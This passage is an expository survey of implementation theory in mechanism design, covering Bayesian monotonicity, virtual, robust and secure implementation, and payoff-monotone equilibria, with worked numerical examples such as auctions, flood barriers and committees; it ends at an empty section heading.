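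The even odds matter because if Fay wanted the desk 60 per cent of the time, Gus would want to reverse even a truthful report, which would raise his chance of getting the desk from 40 to 60 per cent. The manager can deter him by charging a fee for reversing. Suppose the desk is worth 100 to Gus. Reversing is then worth 20 to him if Fay is truthful and 100 if she always claims to want the desk, so a fee of 50 deters him only if she is truthful.

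### Deceptions and Bayesian monotonicity

A deception α specifies which type each agent reports for each possible true type. If the designer applies a social choice function f to the reports, the outcome in state t is f(α(t)) instead of f(t).

Agents can get stuck in a deception that benefits none of them. In an example from *Market tallies* (Vaccari, 2026), one buyer values a better good at 10 and a worse good at 5, while another values them at 6 and 4. The goods cost their sellers nothing. A registry certifies how many buyers there are of each type, and the market cancels all trade if the buyers' reports do not match those counts. If each buyer reports the other's type, the reports still match, but each buyer gets the wrong good. The total gains from trade fall from 14 to 11, and the buyers' own gains fall from 5 and 2 to 3 and 1. Neither buyer will correct their report alone, because the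 reports would then not match the counts and nobody could trade.

To break a deception, the designer needs to reward someone for exposing it, without tempting that person to raise a false alarm. Let t₋ᵢ be the types of all agents other than i. The function f satisfies Bayesian monotonicity if, for every deception that changes the outcome, there are an agent i and an alternative rule y, based only on the others' reports, such that

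E[uᵢ(y(α₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ))) | tᵢ] > E[uᵢ(f(α(t))) | tᵢ] for some type tᵢ, and

E[uᵢ(f(t)) | tᵢ′] ≥ E[uᵢ(y(t₋ᵢ)) | tᵢ′] for every type tᵢ′.

The upper line requires that some type of agent i prefer y to f if everyone follows the deception, and the lower line requires that no type prefer y to f if everyone is truthful. The lower line has to cover every type because the designer doesn't know which type is asking for y. In the desk example, y is Gus's option of reversing the report for a fee.

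The condition is necessary for much the same reason as Maskin monotonicity. Suppose a mechanism implements f, and each agent pretends to be some type and sends the message that type would send. If this leads to a wrong outcome, it cannot be an equilibrium, so some agent would gain by sending a different message. That message was also available when everyone behaved as their true type, but the agent would not have gained by sending it then. The rule y is given by the outcomes this message leads to.

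Serrano and Vohra (2002), in *A Characterization of Virtual Bayesian Implementation*, trace this result to a 1986 paper by Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler. Palfrey and Srivastava then found sufficient conditions for exchange economies, and Jackson (1991), in *Bayesian Implementation*, identified conditions that are both necessary and sufficient in economic environments, where at least two agents would always like to change the outcome. With three or more agents in such an environment, a social choice function is fully implementable in Bayesian Nash equilibrium if and only if it is incentive compatible and Bayesian monotonic. If the designer would accept any of several functions, a closure condition is also necessary. Roughly, if the agents always know which of two groups of states they are in, she must also accept using one of these functions in the first group and another in the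 second.

Serrano proves a version for exchange economies by adapting Maskin's canonical mechanism, including its integer game. Agents report their own types instead of the whole state, and a lone dissenter can replace f with another rule, provided that no type of that agent would gain from the change if the others were truthful. Jackson considered only equilibria without randomisation, but *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design* cites later work showing that the same conditions suffice to implement a single function when agents can randomise.

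### When nobody can expose the deception

Sometimes no agent knows enough to expose a deception. *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design* describes a board that relies on a senior and a junior analyst, each of whom privately sees a high or low signal of demand. The board wants to invest if both signals are high, exit the market if the senior analyst's signal is low, and otherwise carry on. It pays the analysts only if their reports agree. There is then an equilibrium in which both analysts always report the opposite of what they see, and nobody in the firm has a suitable reward for exposing it.

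The board can solve this by giving the chief executive, who always prefers investing to exiting, rough information about what the analysts saw. Suppose this information suggests that two high signals are more likely than two low ones. She can then propose exiting after two high reports and investing after two low ones. This proposal would hurt her if the analysts were truthful, but it helps her if they are lying.

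In other cases, each person's preferences are the same in every state. In an example of Serrano's, four people have a dollar each and care only about money. Two of them sometimes don't know which of two states they are in, and both could gain from a contract that moves money between them depending on the state. But everyone could always pretend to be in a third state, where there is no reason to trade. A reward for exposing this would have to give somebody more money than they would get in the third state, and that person would also want the reward if the third state were the true one. So no mechanism can guarantee the contract, and only a goal that ignores the state is Bayesian monotonic.

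Palfrey and Srivastava showed that unique implementation can be possible without Bayesian monotonicity when values are private, meaning that each agent's payoff depends only on the outcome and their own type. A mechanism can make any incentive compatible goal its only equilibrium outcome if there are at least three agents, no agent is ever indifferent among all outcomes, and agents avoid weakly dominated strategies. This result does not extend to settings where agents have information about what is good for one another.

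### Virtual implementation

The counterexample is a committee of three people who want the same thing. Each privately sees evidence for option a or option b. The right option is the one favoured by at least two pieces of evidence, and every member gets a payoff of 1 if the committee chooses it and 0 otherwise. Each piece of evidence independently favours b with probability 80 per cent. A member with evidence for b thinks b is right with probability 96 per cent. Even a member with evidence for a thinks b is right with probability 64 per cent, the chance that both colleagues saw evidence for b.

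Majority voting always selects the right option if all three members vote truthfully. But if they all vote for b whatever they have seen, their votes carry no information. An alternative rule could then only make the committee choose a more often, and every member thinks b is the better choice. No member therefore has a reason to expose the deception, although it leads to the wrong choice about 10 per cent of the time.

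Serrano and Vohra show that the designer can remove this equilibrium by accepting a small error. With a small probability, she uses a faulty version of majority rule that picks the losing option 4 per cent of the time. She lets any member replace the faulty version with "b for certain". If everyone is truthful, the faulty version is right 96 per cent of the time, so a member with evidence for b gains nothing by replacing it, and a member with evidence for a would lose. If everyone always votes for b, a member with evidence for b expects the faulty version to be right only about 92 per cent of the time and prefers to replace it.

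Their condition, virtual monotonicity, generalises this. The reward for exposing a deception need only beat some incentive compatible rule, not necessarily f, because the designer can run that rule with a small probability. If no agent is ever indifferent among all outcomes, a social choice function is virtually implementable in Bayesian Nash equilibrium if and only if it is incentive compatible and virtually monotonic. The theorem holds even with two agents, but it covers only equilibria in which agents don't randomise, and the proof uses an integer game.

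Abreu and Matsushima had wanted to implement goals through iterated dominance, which requires a stronger condition, measurability. To check it, we group each agent's types that have the same preferences over lotteries. We then consider lotteries that depend on which groups the other agents belong to, since these may separate more types, and repeat until no group splits. A measurable goal treats types that remain in the same group alike. In the committee, both types prefer b to a and there are no other options, so no lottery can separate them, and only a constant choice is measurable. Duggan (1997), in *Virtual Bayesian Implementation*, proposed a different sufficient condition, incentive consistency, which the committee's majority rule also fails.

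The designer can easily tell the types apart by adding a third option, c, that everyone considers worthless. The designer can then offer each member a choice between a for certain and a lottery that gives b with probability 30 per cent and c otherwise. A member with evidence for a values these at 0.36 and 0.19 and takes a, while a member with evidence for b values them at 0.04 and 0.29 and takes the lottery. Serrano and Vohra prove that if every two types of the same agent have different preferences over lotteries in this way, every incentive compatible function is virtually implementable. Almost all environments with three or more outcomes satisfy this condition.

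### Making truth unique with payments

Matsushima showed in 1993 that payments can also replace Bayesian monotonicity. Whitmeyer has since proved that, under certain assumptions, a designer with unlimited payments needs no extra messages either. For any equilibrium of a finite mechanism in which all the agents are willing to take part, there is a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium, pure or mixed, is truthful and gives the designer a payoff arbitrarily close to the original. A pessimistic designer, who expects the worst equilibrium, can therefore use direct mechanisms as safely as an optimistic one, which is not true without payments.

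The designer first makes telling the truth strictly better than any lie for an agent who expects the others to be truthful. An occasional lottery that rewards true reports can do this at little cost. If only one agent has private information, this step is enough. The manager could pay Fay a small sum for saying that she doesn't care.

Two agents with private information can still have an equilibrium in which both lie. In a case adapted from Whitmeyer, each agent privately learns a number, which is 1 with probability 10 per cent and otherwise 0. Each then reports a number, and the pair of reports is the outcome. When the other agent reports 0, an agent gets 0 for telling the truth and −1 for lying. When the other reports 1, these payoffs are reversed. Telling the truth is therefore best if the other agent is truthful, because the other will probably report 0, but lying is best if the other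 agent lies, because the other will probably report 1.

Whitmeyer's remedy is to pair one agent's report of 1 with the other's. For each agent, take 1 if they report 1 and 0 if they do not, then subtract 0.1, the probability of that report under truth. Multiply the two results together and scale the product up, here by 100. Agent 2 pays agent 1 this amount, and a negative figure means that agent 1 pays:

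| | Agent 2 reports 0 | Agent 2 reports 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 reports 0 | 1 | −9 |
| Agent 1 reports 1 | −9 | 81 |

If agent 2 is truthful, the payments in each row average zero. For example, reporting 0 gives agent 1 an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. The payments in each column also average zero if agent 1 is truthful, so the payments do not disturb the truthful equilibrium.

The payments do disturb the lying equilibrium. If both agents lie, agent 1 reports 1 nine times out of ten. Agent 2 then pays 72 on average by reporting 1 and receives 8 by reporting 0, so agent 2 would always report 0. Agent 1 would then also report 0, and agent 2 would respond by reporting 1. This cycle can stop only when each agent reports 1 about 10 per cent of the time. The payments then average close to zero, so each agent's best report depends on the original payoffs, which favour telling the truth.

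With more types, the designer sets aside one report of each agent for reference and pairs off the others, using each only once. Any reports without a partner belong to a single agent, say agent 1. Whitmeyer scales agent 1's payments by K and everyone else's by K². To see why, let dᵢ be what agent i would gain by switching to truth if there were no added payments. In an equilibrium of the new mechanism, nobody gains by switching. Whitmeyer weights and adds these conditions so that the added payments cancel, which leaves

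K·d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ ≤ 0.

When K is large, the payments force everyone except agent 1 to make each report about as often as they would if they were truthful. Agent 1 then loses from any lie, so d₁ is positive unless agent 1 is truthful. The other terms cannot grow with K, so agent 1 can lie only rarely. Everyone's reports now look nearly truthful, and none of the dᵢ can be negative. The inequality therefore requires every dᵢ to be zero, which means nobody lies.

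The argument needs private values because the payments depend only on how often each report occurs. In the earlier game with two liars, 0 and 1 were equally likely and each agent cared whether the other was lying. Both reports were equally common whether the agents lied or told the truth, so no payments based on the reports could remove one equilibrium and keep the other. The types must also be independent. Otherwise, an agent's type would affect what they expected others to report, and the payments might not average to zero for every type.

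Money must also enter payoffs additively, so that agents don't mind the added risk. In the example, one agent may have to pay 81 in a game where the original stakes are 1. A scale of 10 would have been enough, but in general there is no limit on how large the payments may have to be.

Finally, the designer has to know the prior. Suppose the true probability of a 1 is 12 per cent instead of 10. If agent 2 is truthful, agent 1 earns 2 more on average by reporting 1 than by reporting 0. By lying, an agent 1 who holds a 0 loses only 0.76 in the original game, so truth is no longer an equilibrium. With a scale of 10, truth would still have been an equilibrium despite this error.

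## Robust implementation when beliefs are unknown

Whitmeyer's payments can fail if the designer is slightly wrong about the prior. Most Bayesian designs depend on the prior and on the agents agreeing about it. Robert Wilson objected in 1987 that traders may all know the rules of a market, but game theorists also assumed that they all knew one another's probability assessments. "Only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality", he wrote. *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2012) starts from this passage.

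Work on robust implementation separates two things that the standard model combines in an agent's type. The first is the payoff type, which is what the agent knows that bears on anyone's preferences. The second is what the agent believes about the others' payoff types, about their beliefs, and so on. A type space lists the combinations of payoff type and beliefs that might occur. It is small in the standard model because each payoff type comes with a single belief calculated from the prior. It has to be larger when the agents have less common knowledge. A designer who knows nothing about beliefs needs a mechanism that works on every type space.

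### Ex post incentive compatibility

Let t be the agents' payoff types and f the social choice function. The function is ex post incentive compatible if, for every agent i, every t and every false report tᵢ′,

uᵢ(f(t), t) ≥ uᵢ(f(tᵢ′, t₋ᵢ), t).

An agent who later learned everyone's type would then not regret telling the truth, provided the others had told it too. Since truth is a best reply for every combination of the others' types, it is also best on average under any beliefs about those types, so truthful reporting is an equilibrium on every type space. The converse also holds, because some type spaces contain an agent who is certain of the others' types, and that agent will be truthful only if the inequality holds for those types. Bergemann and Morris, in *Robust mechanism design* (2005), show that the equivalence can fail when the designer would accept several outcomes in a state, for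 instance in some settings where payments must balance.

If values are private, the condition is the same as strategy-proofness. Otherwise it is weaker, because it requires truthfulness to be optimal only when the others are truthful. For example, if a rival exaggerates the results of a test drilling, the auctioneer will overestimate the oil field's value, and a bidder may want to understate their own results to compensate.

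Full implementation has to account for how agents respond to one another's lies. Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, study a generalised second-price auction for bidders who have information about one another's values. Truth-telling is an efficient equilibrium and satisfies the ex post condition, but a vast number of other equilibria also satisfy that condition, and most of them are inefficient.

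*Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms* (Bergemann and Morris, 2009) eliminates messages that are never a best reply, round by round, as in rationalizable implementation, but lets an agent hold any belief about the others' payoff types as well as their remaining messages. A mechanism robustly implements f if all surviving messages lead to the outcome f prescribes. This is equivalent to requiring that every equilibrium on every type space give the right outcome. *Strategic and structural uncertainties in robust implementation* (Yamashita, 2014) shows that when values are private, any goal that is implementable in this sense needs only one round of elimination.

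### Three towns and a flood barrier

Bergemann and Morris's main example concerns a public good, which we can take to be a flood barrier shared by n towns. Each town has surveyed its own stretch of river and has a type between 0 and 1. A town values each metre of the barrier at its own type plus g times the sum of the other towns' types. A barrier of height x costs x²/2, so the efficient height is (1 + g(n − 1)) times the sum of all the types.

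Let T be the sum of the other towns' true types and R the sum of their reports. A town with type tᵢ that reports rᵢ pays

(1 + g(n − 1)) × (g·rᵢ·R + rᵢ²/2).

If the town raises its report slightly, the barrier gets higher. Leaving out the common factor, the town gains tᵢ + gT from this and pays an extra gR + rᵢ. It does best when these are equal, so its best report is

rᵢ = tᵢ + g(T − R).

If the others are truthful, T equals R and the town should be truthful too, so truth-telling is an equilibrium for every positive g. If the others overstate their types, the town understates its own to correct the total.

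Now take three towns and let g be 0.3. Before any elimination, each town might lie by as much as 1, so T and R differ by at most 2. A town's best report is then within 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 of the truth, whatever it believes. Once every town knows this about the others, T and R differ by at most 1.2, and no town has reason to lie by more than 0.36. Each round multiplies the largest possible lie by 0.6:

| Rounds of elimination | Largest possible lie |
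|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.216 |
| 5 | 0.078 |
| 10 | 0.006 |

In general, the largest lie after k rounds is (g(n − 1))ᵏ. If g(n − 1) is below 1, only the truth survives every round. If g is negative, the same condition applies to its absolute value. A smaller product is better in practice, because people seldom reason through many rounds. After three rounds, the towns could still lie by about a fifth of the scale, whereas if g were 0.1, they could lie by only 0.008 of it.

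### When values depend too strongly on others

Suppose instead that g is 0.5, so that g(n − 1) is 1. Then any town of type t that is sure the other two are of type 1 − t values each metre at 1. For example, a town of type 0 that is sure the others are of type 1 has the same value as a town of type 1 that is sure the others are of type 0.

No mechanism can separate these towns. At first, every type could send any message, so towns of different types can hold the same expectations about the others' messages. They also place the same value on the barrier, so they have the same best replies. A message that survives the first round for one type therefore survives it for all of them, and the same holds in every later round. Similar beliefs exist for any larger g.

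Bergemann and Morris conclude that robust implementation is impossible when interests are exactly common. For example, if g is 1 and there are two partners, both always want the same outcome, and truth-telling is an equilibrium. But if each expects the other to overstate by 0.2, both understate by 0.2 and the total is 0.4 too low.

It is debatable whether a designer should worry about such beliefs, because with three towns they cannot all be correct. A town of type 0 is sure that the other two are of type 1, but if they were, each of them would be wrongly sure that the other was of type 0. Bergemann and Morris report that if the towns' beliefs come from a common prior and g is between 0 and 1, every equilibrium gives the right outcome, however many towns there are. The stricter condition therefore protects the designer against agents who are confidently wrong about one another. Where that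 is a danger, an ascending auction or another gradual procedure may align the agents' beliefs by revealing information along the way.

### The contraction property

The general condition applies when types affect each agent's preferences through a single number, hᵢ(t), which rises with the agent's own type. In the example, this number is the value of a metre of barrier. Preferences must also be single-crossing, which means an agent who switches from preferring one outcome to preferring another as the number rises never switches back.

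Suppose that each type might send any of several reports, including the true one. The contraction property requires that, unless everyone can only be truthful, some agent i has a type tᵢ and a possible lie rᵢ for which

tᵢ − rᵢ has the same sign as hᵢ(t) − hᵢ(r),

whatever the others' types are and whichever of their possible reports they send. If this agent is understating, for example, the true value of hᵢ must be higher than the reports imply. The others' lies can never cancel out the agent's own.

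Such an agent would gain by raising the report slightly. Under strict ex post incentive compatibility, truth is strictly better than any lie, so an agent whose number was slightly higher than reported would prefer the higher report. By single-crossing, an agent whose number is higher still would also prefer it. The lie is therefore never a best reply, and the same argument removes the remaining lies.

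Strict ex post incentive compatibility and the contraction property are sufficient for robust implementation in the direct mechanism. If any change in an agent's type changes the outcome of f for at least some types of the others, both conditions are also necessary in any mechanism with a compact set of messages, which excludes integer games. Extra messages therefore do not help here, although they were essential in Whitmeyer's three-message game. That game relied on what the agents knew about one another, which a designer who assumes nothing about beliefs cannot do.

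If the weight γᵢⱼ that agent i gives agent j's type can differ across pairs, the contraction property holds if and only if the matrix of absolute weights |γᵢⱼ|, with zeros on the diagonal, has a largest eigenvalue below 1. This condition allows one agent to depend heavily on another. Suppose agent 1 gives agent 2's type a weight of 2, and agent 2 gives agent 1's type a weight of 0.4. A lie by agent 2 can lead agent 1 to lie by twice as much, but this leads agent 2 to lie by only 0.8 times the original amount. The largest eigenvalue is about 0.89, so the lies die out.

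Chung and Ely had already found that, in a symmetric auction with three or more bidders, a bidder's own type must matter more than the sum of the others' types. They used weak dominance because small lies often don't lower a bidder's payoff in their auction. Bergemann and Morris ensure that every lie lowers the bidder's payoff by sometimes allocating the good at random, using probabilities that rise with each bidder's report. They therefore implement the efficient outcome only virtually, meaning with probability close to one.

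For these results, the designer doesn't need to know agents' beliefs, but she still has to know how values depend on types. That knowledge may be hard to separate from beliefs. An agent may care about another agent's type because it contains evidence about a shared unknown, such as the amount of oil in a field. The right weight to give that evidence then depends on how accurate each agent's evidence is, and everyone has to agree about this. Bergemann and Morris can reconcile unknown beliefs with a known dependence of values on types by letting agents receive further information about one another's signals that adds nothing about the values themselves, but they admit that this story is stark. They also cite a result that ex post incentive compatibility is generically impossible when types have several dimensions, although there are exceptions.

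### Using a little knowledge of beliefs

A designer often knows something about agents' beliefs, perhaps from records of past auctions. In *Full Implementation and Belief Restrictions*, Ollár and Penta (2017) use such knowledge to make each agent's best report less sensitive to the others' reports. Their 2014 draft gives a simple recipe in which the designer starts with ex post incentive compatible payments, compensates each agent for the effect of the others' reports, and charges a fee equal to the compensation the agent should expect.

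The recipe works for the three towns even if g is 0.6, which is too high for robust implementation. Suppose the designer knows only that each town expects the others' types to average 0.5, whatever its own type. She adds a payment to town i of

2.2 × 0.6 × rᵢ × (R − 1),

where 2.2 is the common factor 1 + g(n − 1), and 1 is the expected sum of the other two types. The part with R cancels the effect of the others' reports on the town's best report. The fee stops the town from exaggerating its type to increase its compensation. Its best report is now tᵢ + 0.6 × (expected T − 1), which is the truth whatever the others report.

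A small error about beliefs does little harm in this case. If the towns actually expected the others' types to average 0.55, each would overstate its type by at most 0.06, and no town would react to the others' lies. But the new payments are no longer ex post incentive compatible, so a town that knew the others' types would often want to lie.

Ollár and Penta (2021) assume even less in *Efficient Full Implementation via Transfers*. Agents believe that all the others' types have the same mean, but nobody needs to know what it is. The designer can then redistribute the influence that others' reports have on an agent, but cannot reduce the total. If the weights γᵢⱼ add up to the same total for every agent, full implementation is possible if and only if that total is between −1 and 1.

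This assumption helps when positive and negative weights offset each other. Suppose each of three agents puts weights of 0.9 and −0.6 on the other two. The absolute values add up to 1.5, so the standard payments fail. The weights themselves add up to only 0.3, and the designer can succeed by basing payments on a weight of 0.15 for each of the other agents. In the flood-barrier example the weights are already equal, so the assumption doesn't help.

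Spreading the influence evenly also limits the damage from mistakes. Suppose the total influence is 0.6 and one of three agents may miss their best report by 0.01. With equal weights, the largest misreport is about 0.013. If the designer instead ties the other agents' payments to a single agent's report, and that agent makes the mistake, the largest misreport is about 0.016.

### Small changes in beliefs

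Another compromise is to start from beliefs the designer thinks likely and guard only against small departures from them. Marion Oury and Olivier Tercieux studied this in 2012 as "continuous implementation". They required only one good equilibrium, but its outcome had to stay close to the wanted one for all types with nearly the same beliefs. Pei and Strulovici (2021) recount in *Robust Implementation with Costly Information* that even this requires Maskin monotonicity, a restriction that Aghion and colleagues also encountered with sequential mechanisms. Protecting a good equilibrium against small changes in beliefs can therefore be almost as demanding as removing the bad ones.

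An example from Pei and Strulovici shows how a remote doubt can spread. Two investigators can each find out, at a cost, whether a defendant is guilty. A court pays both if their reports match. There are infinitely many possible circumstances, numbered from 0, each slightly less likely than the one before. Neither investigator is biased except in circumstance 0, where investigator 1 is a friend of the defendant and always reports "innocent".

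Investigator 2 cannot tell circumstance 0 from 1, or 2 from 3, and so on. If it is 0 or 1, she thinks 0 is more likely, so she expects Investigator 1 to report "innocent" and does the same. Investigator 1 cannot tell 1 from 2. He thinks 1 is more likely, so he expects her to report "innocent" and also does the same. The same reasoning extends to every later circumstance, so both always report "innocent" in the only equilibrium. In circumstance 1,000, both know that nobody is biased, know that the other knows it, and so on for hundreds of steps, but the court learns nothing from their reports.

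Pei and Strulovici avoid this restriction by considering only doubts whose total probability is small before anyone learns anything. Their court acquits unless both investigators report "guilty", and pays more for agreement on "guilty" than on "innocent". An investigator will then report "innocent" regardless of the facts only if the other is clearly more likely than not to do the same. Doubt can spread from one circumstance to the next only if each is less likely than the last by at least a fixed ratio, so it affects few cases in total. With an extra message to handle unknown investigation costs, mechanisms of this kind can approximately implement almost any goal, but only partially. If the investigators do not care about the verdict, or investigating costs too much, there is always an equilibrium in which neither investigates.

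### Choosing whom to promote

The difference between partial and full robustness can determine who needs to know whom. In *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities*, Makihara (2026) considers a principal who wants to give a good to the agent with the highest valuation, without using money. For example, a firm may want to promote its most productive worker. Workers know their own productivity and that of the colleagues they are linked to, but the firm doesn't know anyone's.

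A promotion is worth more when the promoted worker is more productive. The promoted worker gets its full value, and each colleague gets a fraction of it. For example, a worker with productivity 0.5 might get 0.5 from being promoted but only 0.3 from the promotion of a colleague with productivity 1, so this worker would want to conceal how productive the colleague is.

If the firm only wants truthful reporting to be an ex post equilibrium that selects the best worker, it needs every worker to be linked to at least one other. To guarantee the right promotion whatever the workers believe, it needs at least two workers each linked to everyone else. One such worker is enough if workers also avoid weakly dominated strategies.

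The stronger guarantee is hard to achieve because a worker who is sure that an unseen colleague is the best and will be promoted has no reason to prefer the truth to a lie that leads to the same result. The firm can compare reports from two workers who know everyone, including each other. If they disagree about which of them is better, the firm withholds the promotion with some probability. Makihara sets this probability so that the better worker does not contest the outcome and the other still concedes.

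A firm without two such workers can look for groups in which two members know everyone in the group. If it promotes the best member of the largest such group, only workers outside that group can be better.

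## Bad Nash equilibria in strategy-proof mechanisms

With private values, ex post incentive compatibility makes telling the truth a dominant strategy, so nobody has to predict what the others will do. But the truth may be only weakly dominant. An agent may then do just as well by lying when others lie, so there can be a Nash equilibrium in which several agents lie and the outcome is wrong.

The second-price auction is a familiar example. The highest bidder gets the item and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 10 to Ivy and 6 to Hal. If both bid truthfully, Ivy wins and pays 6. But suppose Hal bids 12 and Ivy bids 0. Hal gets the item for nothing and cannot improve on that. Ivy could win only by bidding more than 12, and would then pay 12 for something worth 10 to her. Neither gains by changing their bid, so this is a Nash equilibrium in which the wrong bidder wins and the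 seller earns nothing.

The same thing happens whenever Hal bids at least 10 and Ivy bids at most 6. In other equilibria, the right bidder wins but pays the wrong price. For example, Ivy may bid 10 while Hal, who expects to lose, bids 1.

### Secure implementation

Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, look for strategy-proof mechanisms that have no bad Nash equilibria. A mechanism securely implements a social choice function if, in every state, the agents have dominant strategies that give the outcome the function selects, and every Nash equilibrium gives that outcome too.

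Let t be the agents' true types and r their reports. In a strategy-proof direct mechanism, the truth is always one of an agent's best replies. False reports therefore form an equilibrium exactly when each agent would do equally well by switching to the truth. The rectangular property requires all such equilibria to be harmless:

if uᵢ(f(r), tᵢ) = uᵢ(f(tᵢ, r₋ᵢ), tᵢ) for every agent i, then f(r) = f(t).

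The auction fails this test. When Hal bids 12, Ivy gets nothing whether she bids 0 or 10. When Ivy bids 0, Hal gets the item for free whether he bids 12 or 6. Both are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, but the item goes to Hal if both lie and to Ivy if both tell the truth.

Saijo and colleagues prove that a social choice function is securely implementable if and only if it is strategy-proof and has the rectangular property. If it meets both conditions, the direct mechanism is sufficient. If it doesn't, adding messages cannot help. In any mechanism whose dominant strategies produce the right outcomes, Hal can send the message meant for someone who values the item at 12, and Ivy the one meant for someone who values it at 0. Neither can gain by switching, because no message earns them more than their own dominant message, and that earns them no more than the message they sent.

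The same two conditions also rule out bad equilibria when agents randomise or have private information. Every Bayesian Nash equilibrium gives the right outcome in the states all agents consider possible, whatever their priors, so the designer doesn't need to know those priors.

### Which rules pass

The rectangular property combines two simpler conditions. Under the first, non-bossiness, no agent can change the outcome without changing their own payoff. The auction violates this condition because Hal can bid less and lower the price Ivy pays without changing his own payoff.

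The second condition, the outcome-rectangular property, requires that if no agent can change the outcome by switching alone from a lie to the truth, the outcome also stays the same when they all switch. Median voting violates this condition. Suppose three colleagues each propose a budget and adopt the middle proposal. All three want 80, but all propose 20. If one of them switches to 80, the middle proposal is still 20, so nobody has a reason to switch alone, but if all three switch, it rises to 80. Saijo and colleagues show that this problem is hard to avoid without payments. If each voter has a favourite point on a line and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction, every securely implementable rule is either dictatorial or inefficient.

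Payments can solve the problem when the decision is a matter of degree. A Groves–Clarke mechanism chooses whatever maximises the total reported value and makes each agent bear the effect on the others. Suppose two flatmates set a thermostat. One prefers 18 degrees and the other 22, and each one's discomfort, measured in pounds, is the square of the difference between the actual temperature and their favourite. The mechanism chooses 20 degrees and charges each flatmate the other's reported discomfort, which is £4. If the first flatmate claims to prefer 16, the temperature falls to 19. Their discomfort drops from £4 to £1, but their payment rises from £4 to £9, so they are £2 worse off. Every lie changes the temperature and leaves the liar worse off, whatever the other reports, so truth-telling is the only equilibrium.

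A fixed supply of a divisible good can also be shared securely, provided that giving everything to one person is never best. Otherwise, one agent could claim to value the good very highly while the others, expecting to get none, report very low values. Serial cost sharing, a method of dividing the cost of a jointly produced good, is secure without this condition.

Yes-or-no decisions are harder because a lie often doesn't change the outcome. When agents' values can be any number, no rule that always maximises the total value is securely implementable, even if the designer can add or remove money. A veto rule is securely implementable if the designer counts the status quo as acceptable in every state. But everyone may then vote no to a project they all want, and the rule qualifies only because the designer has agreed to accept that result.

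### The pivotal mechanism in the laboratory

The pivotal mechanism is a Groves–Clarke mechanism for yes-or-no decisions. Agents report how much they would gain or lose from a project, which goes ahead if the total is positive. An agent whose report changes the decision pays the amount the others lose from the change.

Suppose Ivy would gain 6 from a project and Hal would lose 4, so it should go ahead. But Ivy reports a gain of only 3 and Hal reports a loss of 8, so the project is rejected. Hal pays 3 for overruling Ivy, which is better for him than losing 4. Ivy could get the project approved by reporting a gain above 8, but she would then pay 8 for something worth 6 to her. The false reports are therefore an equilibrium. So is any pair in which Ivy reports a gain of at most 4 and Hal reports a loss of at least 6. If the agents can report a wide range of numbers, about a quarter of all possible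 pairs are bad equilibria, and about another quarter are good ones.

In *Secure Implementation Experiments*, Cason, Saijo and colleagues tested whether these extra equilibria matter. They compared a two-person pivotal mechanism with a two-person Groves–Clarke mechanism of the thermostat kind, which has a single Nash equilibrium. Players saw payoff tables instead of an explanation of the rules, so that the pivotal mechanism's complexity would not confuse them. They chose the dominant strategy just over 80 per cent of the time in the Groves–Clarke mechanism, and significantly less often in the pivotal one.

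The number of equilibria may not be the only reason for this difference. Lying costs players money in the secure mechanism, but many lies in the pivotal mechanism cost them nothing. Saijo and colleagues suggest that people in earlier experiments may have lied because lying cost them little. Healy's experiment with a related mechanism for public goods fits this explanation. Half of all decisions were truthful, and the rest clustered around lies that paid just as well.

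### Would anyone play a dominated strategy?

A critic could reply that the bad equilibria are not worth worrying about. Hal never does better by bidding 12 than by bidding 6, and he does worse if Ivy bids something in between, so if he is at all unsure of her bid, he should bid truthfully. Every untruthful bid in a second-price auction is weakly dominated, so a designer who trusts agents to avoid weakly dominated strategies can use the auction as it stands. By this argument, requiring secure implementation excludes good rules because of equilibria that no sensible person would play.

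Velez and Brown (2026), in *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, agree about some of these equilibria but not others. They assume that people make mistakes, but make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff. Behaviour is payoff-monotone if agents send one message more often than another exactly when it earns them more on average, given what the others do. An approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium is a Nash or Bayesian Nash equilibrium that payoff-monotone behaviour can approach.

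The equilibrium in which Hal wins does not meet this standard. Bidding her true value of 10 never earns Ivy less than any other bid, so she must bid 10 at least as often as any other amount, which means at least one time in 13 if there are 13 possible bids. Hal's bid of 12 would then sometimes win at a price of 10, which is 4 more than the item is worth to him, so he would do better to bid 6.

Some equilibria with the wrong price meet the standard. If Ivy almost always bids 10, Hal loses with any lower bid, so he has little reason to prefer one lower bid to another. He may choose at random among the whole numbers from 1 to 9, and Ivy then pays 5 on average instead of 6.

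For other rules, the argument removes every bad equilibrium. Suppose two people would like to swap houses. Each points to a house, and they swap only if each points to the other's. If both point to their own, neither can bring about the swap alone, so not swapping is also an equilibrium. But pointing to the other's house is never worse than pointing to one's own, so under payoff-monotone behaviour each person must do it at least half the time. Pointing to one's own house then means giving up a good chance of a swap.

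Velez and Brown prove that a direct mechanism has no plausible bad equilibria under any common prior if and only if the goal is strategy-proof and non-bossy. Joint lies like those in median voting are no longer an obstacle. The requirement is even weaker if agents consider every combination of the others' types possible. A lie can then change the outcome without hurting the liar in one case, as long as it hurts the liar in some other case. The table applies these results to several well-known rules.

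| Rule | Secure? | No plausible bad equilibria under any common prior? | None if agents rule nothing out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents choose in a fixed order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Groves–Clarke for a divisible public good | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Median voting | No | Yes | Yes |
| Top trading cycles (house swaps) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uniform rule (rationing) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Second-price auction | No | No | Yes |
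| Deferred acceptance (school places) | No | No | Yes |

The auction improves when bidders know less because Hal's lies become risky. If Ivy's value might be 3, he could miss a bargain by bidding 1, and if it might be 8, he could overpay by bidding 9. In theory, even a tiny probability of these cases is enough to deter him. But the expected cost of lying is then tiny too, so the guarantee may apply only to behaviour very close to equilibrium.

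These results show which equilibria experienced players might settle on, but not how quickly. Feedback may help. Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) tested several versions of the uniform rule, which shares out a limited quantity among people who want different amounts. Giving subjects non-binding feedback while still choosing their reports greatly improved the results, but a version designed to make the dominant strategy obvious did not.

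### What happens when lies are free

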